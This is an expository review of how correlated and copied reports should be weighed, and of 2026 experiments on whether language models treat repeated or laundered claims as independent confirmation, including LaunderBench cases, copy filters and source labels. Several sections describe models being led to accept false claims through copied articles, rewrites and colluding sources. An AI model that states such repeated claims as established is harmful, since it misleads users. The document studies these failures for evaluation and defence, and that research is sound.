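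Chains combine in the same way. Suppose two chains for a yes-or-no claim each have five transmitters who are 90% reliable, and the last person in each says yes. If the claim starts at even odds, one chain alone raises its probability to 0.66. Two chains that share only an accurate origin raise it to 0.80. If they also share their first four transmitters, they raise it to only 0.70, and adding more people who report from the fourth transmitter can't raise it above 0.705. This is why Ibn Hibban wanted to know at which step the corroboration came in, and why the many people who heard the hadith on intentions from Yahya add so little support for it.

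### Reports that are partly independent

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. For example, three reporters may interview the same witness but take their own notes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose *k* people each estimate how many minutes the bridge stayed open. Their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. For *m* independent estimates it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

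*m* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Five estimates correlated at 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. As *k* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so even a million estimates correlated at 0.5 are worth less than two independent ones. After the first few estimates, a source with different faults is far more useful than another source of the same kind.

The formula is for numerical estimates and only approximate for yes-or-no claims. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, needed exact values to test language models against. In their set-up, a source may be right or wrong, and three reports repeat its answer with occasional mistakes of their own. Every report is 65% reliable, but the correlation between their errors varies. The table shows how strong the evidence from three agreeing reports is, with the formula's values and the resulting probabilities added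 for comparison.

| Correlation | Exact worth in independent reports | Clemen and Winkler's formula | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The formula's results are slightly too high in the middle rows, but much closer than counting all three reports in full. Counting them as one report would give too low a result, because separate notes on the same interview add some evidence.

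Sources can also make correlated errors without copying each other. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, had 13 agents built on five small open models answer multiple-choice questions. Her method gave agents that shared a base model, or agreed unusually often, about one vote between them. On 10,000 questions, this discounting raised accuracy from 67.4% under majority voting to 70.7%. But dependent sources can still be right. In tests with 2,852 smaller groups of agents, discounting helped only when the largest set of similar agents was less accurate than the rest. When that set was the most accurate, discounting discarded good votes. Berti-Equille found no way to tell these two cases apart without some questions with known answers.

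### What agreement is evidence of

Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, starts from the witnesses' agreement and asks what could have caused it. In Tucker's example, two friends ate at a restaurant and can't remember its phone number. One, pressed for a guess, blurts out seven digits. The other, who didn't hear this, blurts out the same seven. Two random guesses would match about once in ten million tries, so the digits almost certainly have a common origin, most likely the restaurant's real number. Tucker concludes that individually unreliable witnesses can produce knowledge together.

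Tucker's method has three steps. The investigator first compares how probable the witnesses' agreement is with and without a common origin. If a common origin looks likely, the investigator then traces how the information travelled, to rule out copying or collusion, and finally asks what the origin was. Tucker counts witnesses as independent if no information passed between them. A witness who talks only because a friend has already broken a vow of silence can still be independent, as long as the witness doesn't know what the friend said.

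The phone-number example works only if each guess is at least slightly better than chance. Suppose each friend has a 1% chance of recalling the real number and otherwise picks at random. If they give the same number, Laplace's formula for two agreeing witnesses puts the chance that it is right at 99.9%. If both friends were guessing at random, a match would be very unlikely, but the shared number would be no more likely to be right than any other. *Convergence arguments in the philosophy of science* (2026) similarly argues that voters who lack knowledge still lack it when they agree, however different their backgrounds. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) defends an exception, arguing that testimonies that don't support a claim individually can still support it jointly if they agree on incidental details.

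A plausible mistake is a harder test. In a variation on the Aldmouth story, the storm comes on the night the clocks go forward. The keeper and a lorry driver, who never meet, each see from their phones that the bridge jammed at 11.30 pm and closed at 2.30 am. Both report that the jam lasted three hours, when it lasted only two.

Suppose 60% of witnesses allow for the clock change and 40% forget, and that two and three hours seem equally likely beforehand. If the bridge was open for three hours, 60% of witnesses would say three. If it was open for two, 40% would say three. Each report of three hours multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so two such reports make three hours 69% likely. A reader who didn't know about the clocks might assume that the mistaken 40% were spread evenly over ten wrong answers. They would multiply the odds by 15 for each report and arrive at 99.6%.

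By Tucker's definition the two witnesses are independent, since neither told the other anything. But their errors have a shared cause, which tracing their movements and phone calls would never reveal. Tucker does recognise that accounts can match without any communication between their sources. Identical exam essays suggest copying, but identical mathematics exams may not, because many students can reach the best solution separately. Shared interests can also produce matching accounts. The losing side in a civil war has reason to tell foreign powers that the enemy is weak, whether or not its members have compared stories.

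Tucker's argument holds if the investigator asks how easily the witnesses could have made this particular mistake, as an editor does with an error shared by two manuscripts. With seven random digits, a shared mistake is obviously unlikely, but for most ordinary claims someone has to know what could have misled the witnesses, such as the clocks. More detail helps only if it bears on the disputed point. If the keeper and the driver both remembered the name of the barge stuck beside the bridge, that would be good evidence that they were there, but not that their arithmetic was right.

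## Whether models mistake repetition for confirmation

An exact copy of a report should not change a reader's confidence, while a partly independent report should raise it by an amount the reader can calculate. Several experiments, most of them from 2026, have tested language models against this standard. Small and older models often count copies as new evidence. The strongest recent models can weigh related reports almost perfectly when the prompt explains how the reports are related. For these models, the usual advice about copies can do harm.

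### What copies in the news look like

Metales and colleagues used a detector that linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy elsewhere. The detector splits each article into overlapping runs of five words. For any two articles, it estimates the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that appear in either, and links the two if the result is at least 0.6. This produced 12,243 groups of linked articles, of which 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved more than ten.

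They also labelled 150 linked pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One licensed the article from the other or from a third party | 22 |
| Both reproduced a press release | 8 |
| An aggregator republished the article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked some of them blind. More than half of the 123 real links did not involve a news agency, so a reader who looked only for agency credits would miss most of the copying.

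The detector works well on lightly edited articles. When the researchers removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of 200 articles, it still linked 92% of them to the originals. But when three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, it linked none of the 600 rewrites. The 18.9% figure is therefore almost no use for estimating how much news outlets rewrite from one another.

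### Three copies of an invented claim

In the experiment on invented people, each report was an outlet's name followed by one sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in Lima." Four models judged whether the claim was true. Without reports, none accepted more than 1% of the false claims. The table gives the share they accepted with different sets of reports.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
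|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
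| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The four models went wrong in different ways. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets but not to repetition within one outlet, while phi4 responded to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could make little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but the model accepted the claim every time it was given three different wordings. Different wording is now only weak evidence of separate reporting, because any language model can reword an article in seconds.

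The two small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but that explains only part of its drop, and Metales and colleagues found no full explanation. Acceptance also fell when the three identical copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News, to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower acceptance may be sensible, since three rival newsrooms rarely publish the same sentence.

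Repetition had much less effect on claims about subjects already familiar to the models. Three copies raised acceptance of false versions of known facts from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of genuine updates to known facts rose about as little, so this resistance applies to true information too.

### Repetition against a better source

A model might still resist repetition if the repeated claim came from a poor source and a better source contradicted it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model saw two small tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and had to choose an answer. The researchers measured how far the choice moved when they added invented sources to the tables:

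source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

The subtraction removes any preference that comes from the facts themselves. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The researchers then gave the social media claim extra support against a government agency, in three ways:

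- Two accounts each had their own copy of the table. Every model now preferred the social media claim, and preferences moved by 34 percentage points on average.
- Both account names appeared above a single copy of the table. The models stayed with the government, and the average movement was 6 points.
- One account's table appeared twice. Every model preferred the repeated claim, and the average movement was 30 points.

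Most of the effect came from the repeated text. Adding a second table alone had nearly as much effect as adding both a second table and a second supporter, while adding only a second supporter had little effect.

A difference in tasks may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the previous experiment, in which Llama 3.2 accepted no claims from three copies at one outlet. The same small Llama model was among the 13 tested here. Metales and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, and the model could answer no. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two claims, so a slight preference for the repeated one was enough to decide the answer.

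Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples, worked better. The researchers made a trainable copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and kept the original frozen for comparison. The training minimised

0.2 × *D*(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

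where *D* measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the model's ordinary preferences in place. The second trains it to answer as if each table had appeared only once.

The training examples used newspapers and individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media. The training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. But the extra tables in the test were always word-for-word copies, so the test can't show whether the trained model would still give proper credit to an independent report.

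### The same argument in different words

On the web, repeated claims are usually reworded and mixed with opposing arguments. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web documents on both sides of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered without documents. They were then given either distinct documents that opposed their answer or paraphrases of a single opposing document.

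Paraphrases changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, and distinct documents did so in 63% to 68%. Naphade concludes that paraphrasing one argument can be more persuasive than adding independent support. The evidence is mixed, though, because when an answer did change, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases but only 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. Those averages leave out the questions on which the model never changed its answer, so the two sets of questions may not be comparable.

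Larger models responded less to documents of any kind. A model that barely responds to documents will also ignore good independent evidence, so this should not count as a defence against copies.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer an equation for how much a message moves a model, and it suggests why models might mishandle both copies and real confirmation. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability the model gives to answer *y* before the message, and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Then

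*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)ʷ × *e*^φ(*y*)

The exponent *w* is the weight the model gives to its earlier view, and φ is the push towards the answer in the message. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have *w* = 1. In arithmetic tests on nine open models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65.

When a second message arrives, the model discounts its existing view, including the effect of the first message. Suppose *w* is 0.4, the model starts out undecided between two answers, and two equally strong messages support the same one. The first message moves the log odds by φ. After the second, the total is 0.4φ + φ, or 1.4φ, so the second message has added only 40% as much as the first. It should have added 100% if it was independent and nothing if it was a copy. The model would therefore undercount independent messages and overcount copies, unless something in the messages made it treat copies differently.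 Kawada and Kellis report that successive messages did add up to less than the sum of their separate effects.

The models were also much easier to persuade of errors they were already inclined to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, but accepted similar wrong answers it had never given in only 6%. This is a problem for teams of agents built on the same model. If one agent makes a mistake, the next is likely to accept it and may treat it as confirmation of its own answer.

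The same wrong answer could help a weak model and harm a strong one. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a hint containing a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of hint cut it from 76% to 22%.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model counts copies as evidence, one remedy is to remove the copies. Metales and colleagues tried this with a model that keeps training on incoming news. A second model, the judge, decided which claims the first could learn. With copy filtering on, the judge received only the earliest report from each detected group of copies.

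The text detector can't link rewrites, so they added a second one based on names, numbers, dates and quotations. It calculates

novelty = (items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one) ÷ (all items in the later article)

and treats the later article as a copy if the result is below 0.4. Suppose a rewritten Aldmouth article mentions the town, the day, the keeper's name and the three hours, all taken from the original, and adds one new figure. One item in five is new, so the score is 0.2 and the filter removes the article. A reporter who had interviewed a lorry driver and the harbour master might have three new items in five, for a score of 0.6, and that article would stay.

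The researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors. The table shows the share of claims the judges accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, filtered | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in word-for-word or lightly edited copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
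| False, from two sources that agreed to lie | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The filter works well against copying but does nothing about collusion, because liars who write their own articles leave no copied text to detect. The first row somewhat overstates the filter's performance, since the researchers had used the same text detector to find those groups of copies. The rewrites did not have this problem.

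The filter reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had accepted many true claims only because several outlets repeated them. The filter gave it no better reason to believe them, so it stopped accepting them along with the false ones.

The novelty test caught 91% of the machine rewrites by phi4, 81% of those by Llama 3.2 and 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles about the same event. But it caught just 17% of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It also can't distinguish an article in which a minister confirms something from one in which the minister denies it.

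A simpler policy would be to skip the judge and accept a claim once enough sources report it. In a simulation, a rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two separate groups of copies worked better. Each lie had ten copies, and the text detector caught each copy with probability 0.92, so the chance that it missed at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, and 57% of the copied lies got through. A liar could easily raise that share by sending more copies. The two-group rule also rejected half of the truths, because half of them came from a single source.

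### Telling the model to count each source once

The alternative is to leave the copies in place and tell the model about them, as the notes in the first experiment did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many false claims with the note as without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim. If three copies count as one source, Gemini should have accepted the claims about as often as it did with a single report, which was 64% of the time. It also rejected true claims about invented people, so the note apparently acted as a warning rather than correcting the count of sources. A plain table of each report's original source, with no instruction, had nearly the same effect on Gemini.

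Shao and colleagues cite a related finding from *Copies or Sources?* (2026), a study of how models count restated evidence. The study found that statements about sources could also weaken the effect of documents that were not copies, equivalent to cutting the odds by about 4% to 11%.

Their own experiment tested newer models on the setup from the previous section, in which three reports, each 65% reliable, pass on one source's answer to a yes-or-no question. Each case had two such sources. The prompt gave the starting probability, the reliability of the sources and reports, and a label showing which source each report came from. The next table shows what each report is worth as the errors become more correlated.

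| Correlation | Source is right | Report misstates the source | First report adds | Second adds | Third adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last four columns use independent reports as their unit and assume that all three reports agree. In the top row, the source is always right and errors arise separately in each report, so each report is a new check on the truth. In the bottom row, the reports are perfect copies of a source that is often wrong, so reports after the first add nothing. In the rows between, a second report mainly helps establish what the source said. Once that is fairly clear, a third adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the source is right.

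The researchers ran 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of correlation, on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Without any advice, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers, so they had no double-counting to correct.

The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the others. Opus and Sol followed it in every case, and their answers got worse. Suppose the starting odds are even, the correlation is 0, and all six reports say yes. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, so the right answer is 97.6% for yes. Counting only two reports lowers it to 77.5%. The rule can even favor the wrong answer. If each source's first report says no and the other two say yes, the right answer is 77.5% for yes, but the rule gives 22.5%.

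The table shows how the instruction changed the average squared error, so positive numbers mean worse answers.

| Correlation | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | No clear change |
| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | No clear change |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | No clear change |

For Opus and Sol, an increase of 0.044 from almost nothing means that their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction did help Haiku when the reports were close to exact copies. Without it, Haiku gave three perfect copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, when they were worth 1. Luna often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction helped it a little by getting it to use the reports at all, but Luna rarely applied the rule correctly.

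A milder note was safer. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It didn't raise the average error of any of the four models by more than 0.0002, but it also helped Haiku much less, reducing its error on perfect copies by only 0.003. Before using the stricter rule, a developer would need to check whether the model overcounts and whether the reports it will receive are really copies.

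### Why the results differ

The older models in the same test did much worse than Opus and Sol. Qwen2.5 32B gave three perfect copies the weight of 3.4 reports and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5, so both treated the copies as stronger evidence than three independent reports. Haiku 5.5 is recent but still gave the copies nearly three times their proper weight, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this.

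Some of the difference may come from how much the models could reason before answering. Opus and Sol could reason briefly, while the researchers had switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. In a later run, Haiku had to answer without showing any working, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Schuster and colleagues allowed no reasoning. But step-by-step reasoning barely changed the answers in Naphade's experiment, where the models had to weigh arguments and had no probabilities to calculate, so it probably helps most when the task is a calculation.

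The models' accuracy also depended on how much information the prompt contained. When Shao and colleagues withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given those numbers. The comparison is harsh, because nobody could have calculated the exact answer from the prompt with numbers missing. Both models still gave less weight to more closely related reports.

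Opus and Sol treated a paraphrase just like an exact copy when a label identified the report it came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, still accepted 36% of false claims even with a note marking the reports as rewrites. Rewrites on the open web usually have no label, and the experiment did not test whether Opus or Sol could recognise unlabelled ones.

People can also fail to allow for shared sources, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In experiments Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published in 2019, many participants counted the same information twice, but they did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the overlap. Repetition alone also makes statements seem truer to people, and Schuster and colleagues compare their models' behaviour to this effect.

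In another set of experiments from 2019, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the articles relied on one primary source as when each relied on a different one. This was true even when participants had just said that separate sources were more believable.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language models for the same gap using medical research, where one clinical trial can lead to several papers. In one task, a model picks which of two new papers has a given relation to the evidence it already has, such as coming from the same trial. In a separate task, it combines a new paper with that evidence, and it makes an error if it marks the paper as independent corroboration when the trial is already included. A higher confidence score alone doesn't count as an error, because a second paper on the same trial can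 add real detail. Models that could recognise the shared trial did not reliably allow for it when they combined the evidence.

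## Whether models act on the source chains they can see

A model that can identify which papers come from the same trial may still count them as separate evidence. To use a source chain, a model has to work out who got the claim from whom, then use that to decide how strongly to state the claim. If another model will write the final answer, the first model also has to pass that judgment on. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model can have one and lack the next.

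### Reading the chain

Jiao and colleagues tested how well a model reads source chains. In each chain, a witness tells a second person, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model had to label each person as having seen the event, received a first-hand report or received a relayed one. Labeling a relayed report as first-hand is the most serious mistake because it makes the claim look better supported than it is.

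The researchers presented each chain both as shuffled sentences and as a plain list of who told whom. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in either format. GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand even with the list. GPT-4o made no mistakes with the shuffled sentences but did worse with the list, getting 29 of 60 relayed reports wrong, and its accuracy fell with each further step in the chain.

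A faulty definition in an earlier version of the test made the models appear not to understand source chains. The definition described people as "told" if a specific named person had told them the fact, so a relayed report with a known teller counted as first-hand. The models' answers followed that definition.

### Marking the source in the grammar

Some languages mark the source of a statement in their grammar, which linguists call evidentiality. In Turkish, *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* both mean that Ahmet saw Ali, but they have different past-tense endings. The first traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed this, and the second that the speaker heard about it or inferred it. In English, adding a word like "reportedly" is optional.

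The choice of ending also depends on how much the speaker trusts the source. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." or "According to the lady next door, the water...". The news is second-hand in both. Among completions that used either ending, speakers chose the witness ending 68% of the time for trusted sources and 52% for less trusted ones. The speakers were adjusting how strongly they committed to the claim, but neither ending shows how many people the news had passed through.

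People use the witness ending more often for trusted sources, but ten language models did not do so reliably. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction as people, using it for 98.5% of trusted sources and 88.9% of less trusted ones. Orbita shifted the other way, using it for 67.5% of trusted sources and 81.5% of less trusted ones, and most of the others showed no clear effect. The models were mostly small, and some rarely produced a usable ending, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best models.

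### Five pages and one guess

The main test in LaunderBench examines how strongly models word their answers in English. In one example, a user asks when the town of Veramoor was founded. Every page the model receives gives the year 1204. The pages cite one another in a chain that ends at an anonymous forum post, whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the anonymous guess.

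Jiao and colleagues count GPT-4o-mini's answer as citation laundering, even if the guess happens to be right.

The benchmark has 100 cases like this on invented subjects, each with five pages. In 34 cases, the citations form a line. In 33, all the other pages cite the origin directly, and in the remaining 33, two chains that look separate lead to the same origin. The origins include forum guesses, hunches on personal blogs, unsourced wiki edits and satire that later pages cited as fact. Claude Opus wrote the cases and a program set the links. GPT-5.5 then checked that it had no prior knowledge of the subject and that the origin was weak. About 40% of first drafts failed these checks.

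A model that doubted everything would get a perfect score on these cases, so 96 of them have a matched control in which independent records support the same claim. One case claims that an invented alloy called Karneth bronze melts at about 924 °C. In the weak version, the claim depends on a hunch from a hobbyist with a garage furnace, while in the control, a laboratory measurement and an entry in a certified registry support it.

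Another model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Its judgments matched the majority view of five human annotators on all 72 answers sampled.

Seven of the twelve models stated between 29% and 96% of the weak-origin claims as established. The other five did so for 0% to 5%, but still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so their low rates don't just reflect general caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the 79% rate, and often objected that the pages had placeholder web addresses. With a plainer prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still stated none of the weak-origin claims as established.

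Models that laundered claims usually gave agreement between sources as a reason. Among the six models with the highest laundering rates, 79% of the answers that called a weak claim established mentioned such agreement. The arrangement of the links also affected laundering. GPT-4.1 laundered 33 of the 34 claims where each page cited the previous one, but only 7 of the 33 where every page cited the origin directly.

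The researchers also added an editor's note to one page, saying that the figure came from a single unsupported source. With the note, none of the twelve models stated more than 4 of the 100 claims as established, which shows that they could all use the conclusion when a page stated it explicitly.

### Changing only the links

The weak cases differ from the controls in their wording as well as their links, so a model could do well by detecting the words "just a hunch" without checking who cited whom. The researchers therefore built 100 pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral style and only two citations differed. All the pages led back to a single registry entry in one version and to two separate entries in the other.

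The table shows how many claims out of 100 each model stated as established.

| Model | Main test, weak origin | Links only, one origin | Links only, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
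| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, also did so, accepting 18 of 100 claims in one version and 99 in the other. Haiku and Sonnet had laundered almost nothing in the main test but accepted most of the single-origin claims here, so in the main test they had evidently reacted to the origin's own wording. When the researchers rewrote the registry entries as personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims in either version.

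Some models could read the links but did not use them. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the origins correctly in 84 of the cases with one origin and 97 of those with two, yet it accepted 98 claims in both versions. In one answer, Haiku named the registry entries correctly and then described them as "a chain of independent sources".

A model that accepts both versions may have followed the links and decided that one registry entry is enough to establish a melting point. Claude Opus seems to have had a much stricter standard, since it accepted only half the claims that had two origins. The experiment shows which models change their answers at this level of evidence, and others might change theirs with weaker or stronger records.

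### Recognising a weak source and using that knowledge

Jiao and colleagues tested what would stop GPT-4o-mini from laundering claims by giving it progressively more help on 30 of the weak cases. It still stated 22 claims as established when given a complete list of the links, 6 when given a list of the origins, and 4 when given its own written diagnosis of the sources. It laundered none when the prompt included a verdict on what kind of source the claim had.

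Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap with sources' track records. In their invented scenarios, two observers disagree about something, such as which of two states an object is in. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it would accept. They then swapped the records and calculated

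effect of swap = P(accepts B, B has the better record) − P(accepts B, A has the better record)

The effect is 0 for a model that ignores the records and 100 percentage points for one that always sides with the better observer. Another comparison measured how much the model's choice changed when two relayed reports came from two original observations instead of one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate origins |
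|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 75 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 35 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 42 points |

All five models could tell which observer had the better track record, but they differed greatly in how much they used that information. GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records but responded more strongly than the others when claims had separate origins, a contrast that a single score for "using sources" would hide.

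Zhang and colleagues do not mark any choice as correct, because the scenarios leave the truth open. Still, an observer who is right half the time on a two-answer question provides no evidence either way, so it is sensible to side with the observer who has the better record if nothing else distinguishes them. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record.

They also tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. For the two models with 27 billion parameters, restating the facts in the prompt raised the effect of swapping records by 25 points in one and 9 in the other. Organising the same facts by source made no clear further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect by another 39 and 47 points, respectively. These changes had little effect on the smallest model.

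Shao and colleagues also found that grouping the reports under source headings improved the average accuracy of their four models only slightly, and at one level of correlation it made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse. Models seem to benefit much more from a rule or a verdict than from a tidier layout of the same evidence.

The medical experiments in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* are harder to interpret. In one example, GPT-5.5 saw the main paper from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and then a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial, ARISE. It picked ARISE as the independent study in all ten attempts. But when a separate prompt asked it to combine the later STRIVE paper with the first, it marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney drug.

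This looks odd next to GPT-5.5's results when only the links changed. The prompts may explain some of the difference. The researchers told GPT-5.5 that a second paper from the same trial is not independent when they asked it to pick the independent study, but not in the basic prompt for combining papers. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper. When the researchers told it to group papers by trial in two later examples, it went from making the mistake in four of five attempts to making it in none, and it still gave credit to the separate trials. Qwen3 4B made the mistake every time, with or without the instruction.

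Only five of the study's examples test this question cleanly, and repeated attempts at the same example don't make the sample larger. The study is good evidence that the gap can occur in real medical papers, but it doesn't establish how often.

### Passing the judgment on

When one model reads the sources and another writes the answer, the first has to pass on its judgment of the sources. Jiao and colleagues had each of four models write a short summary of the pages for each weak case, then answer the question from its own summary, without the pages. In another version, either the model itself or Claude Opus supplied a label indicating whether the claim had independent sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting, and the label accompanied the summary.

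| Model | Weak cases it labelled correctly | Stated as established, summary only | With its own label | With Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 weak cases when the prompt asked about their sources, but it stated 76 claims as established when it had only its own summary. When its label was attached, it stated only 3 claims as established, all from cases it had labelled wrongly.

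Jiao and colleagues say that the judgment "is lost in the handoff", but this is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o had also presented 72 of the claims as established when it answered directly from the pages. It seems to have judged the sources well only when prompted to, and the label then made that judgment available when it wrote the answer.

The label worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a structured data field, and with either one, the four models accepted all the controls. A warning that Claude Opus wrote in its own words also prevented laundering, but the models accepted only 344 of 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added doubts about things other than independence.

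Models follow wrong labels about as often as correct ones. The researchers tested this with labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which wrongly described 41 of the weak cases as having independent sources. The four answering models stated the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was correct.

The answering model has little basis for rejecting a wrong label, because it can't see the pages and its prompt tells it to take the label into account. A label that wrongly reports independent sources will also usually agree with a confident summary. The models follow the label even when it conflicts with the summary. In another test, they received their own summaries, which were typically confident, with correct warnings from Opus, and they followed the warnings in all 400 cases.

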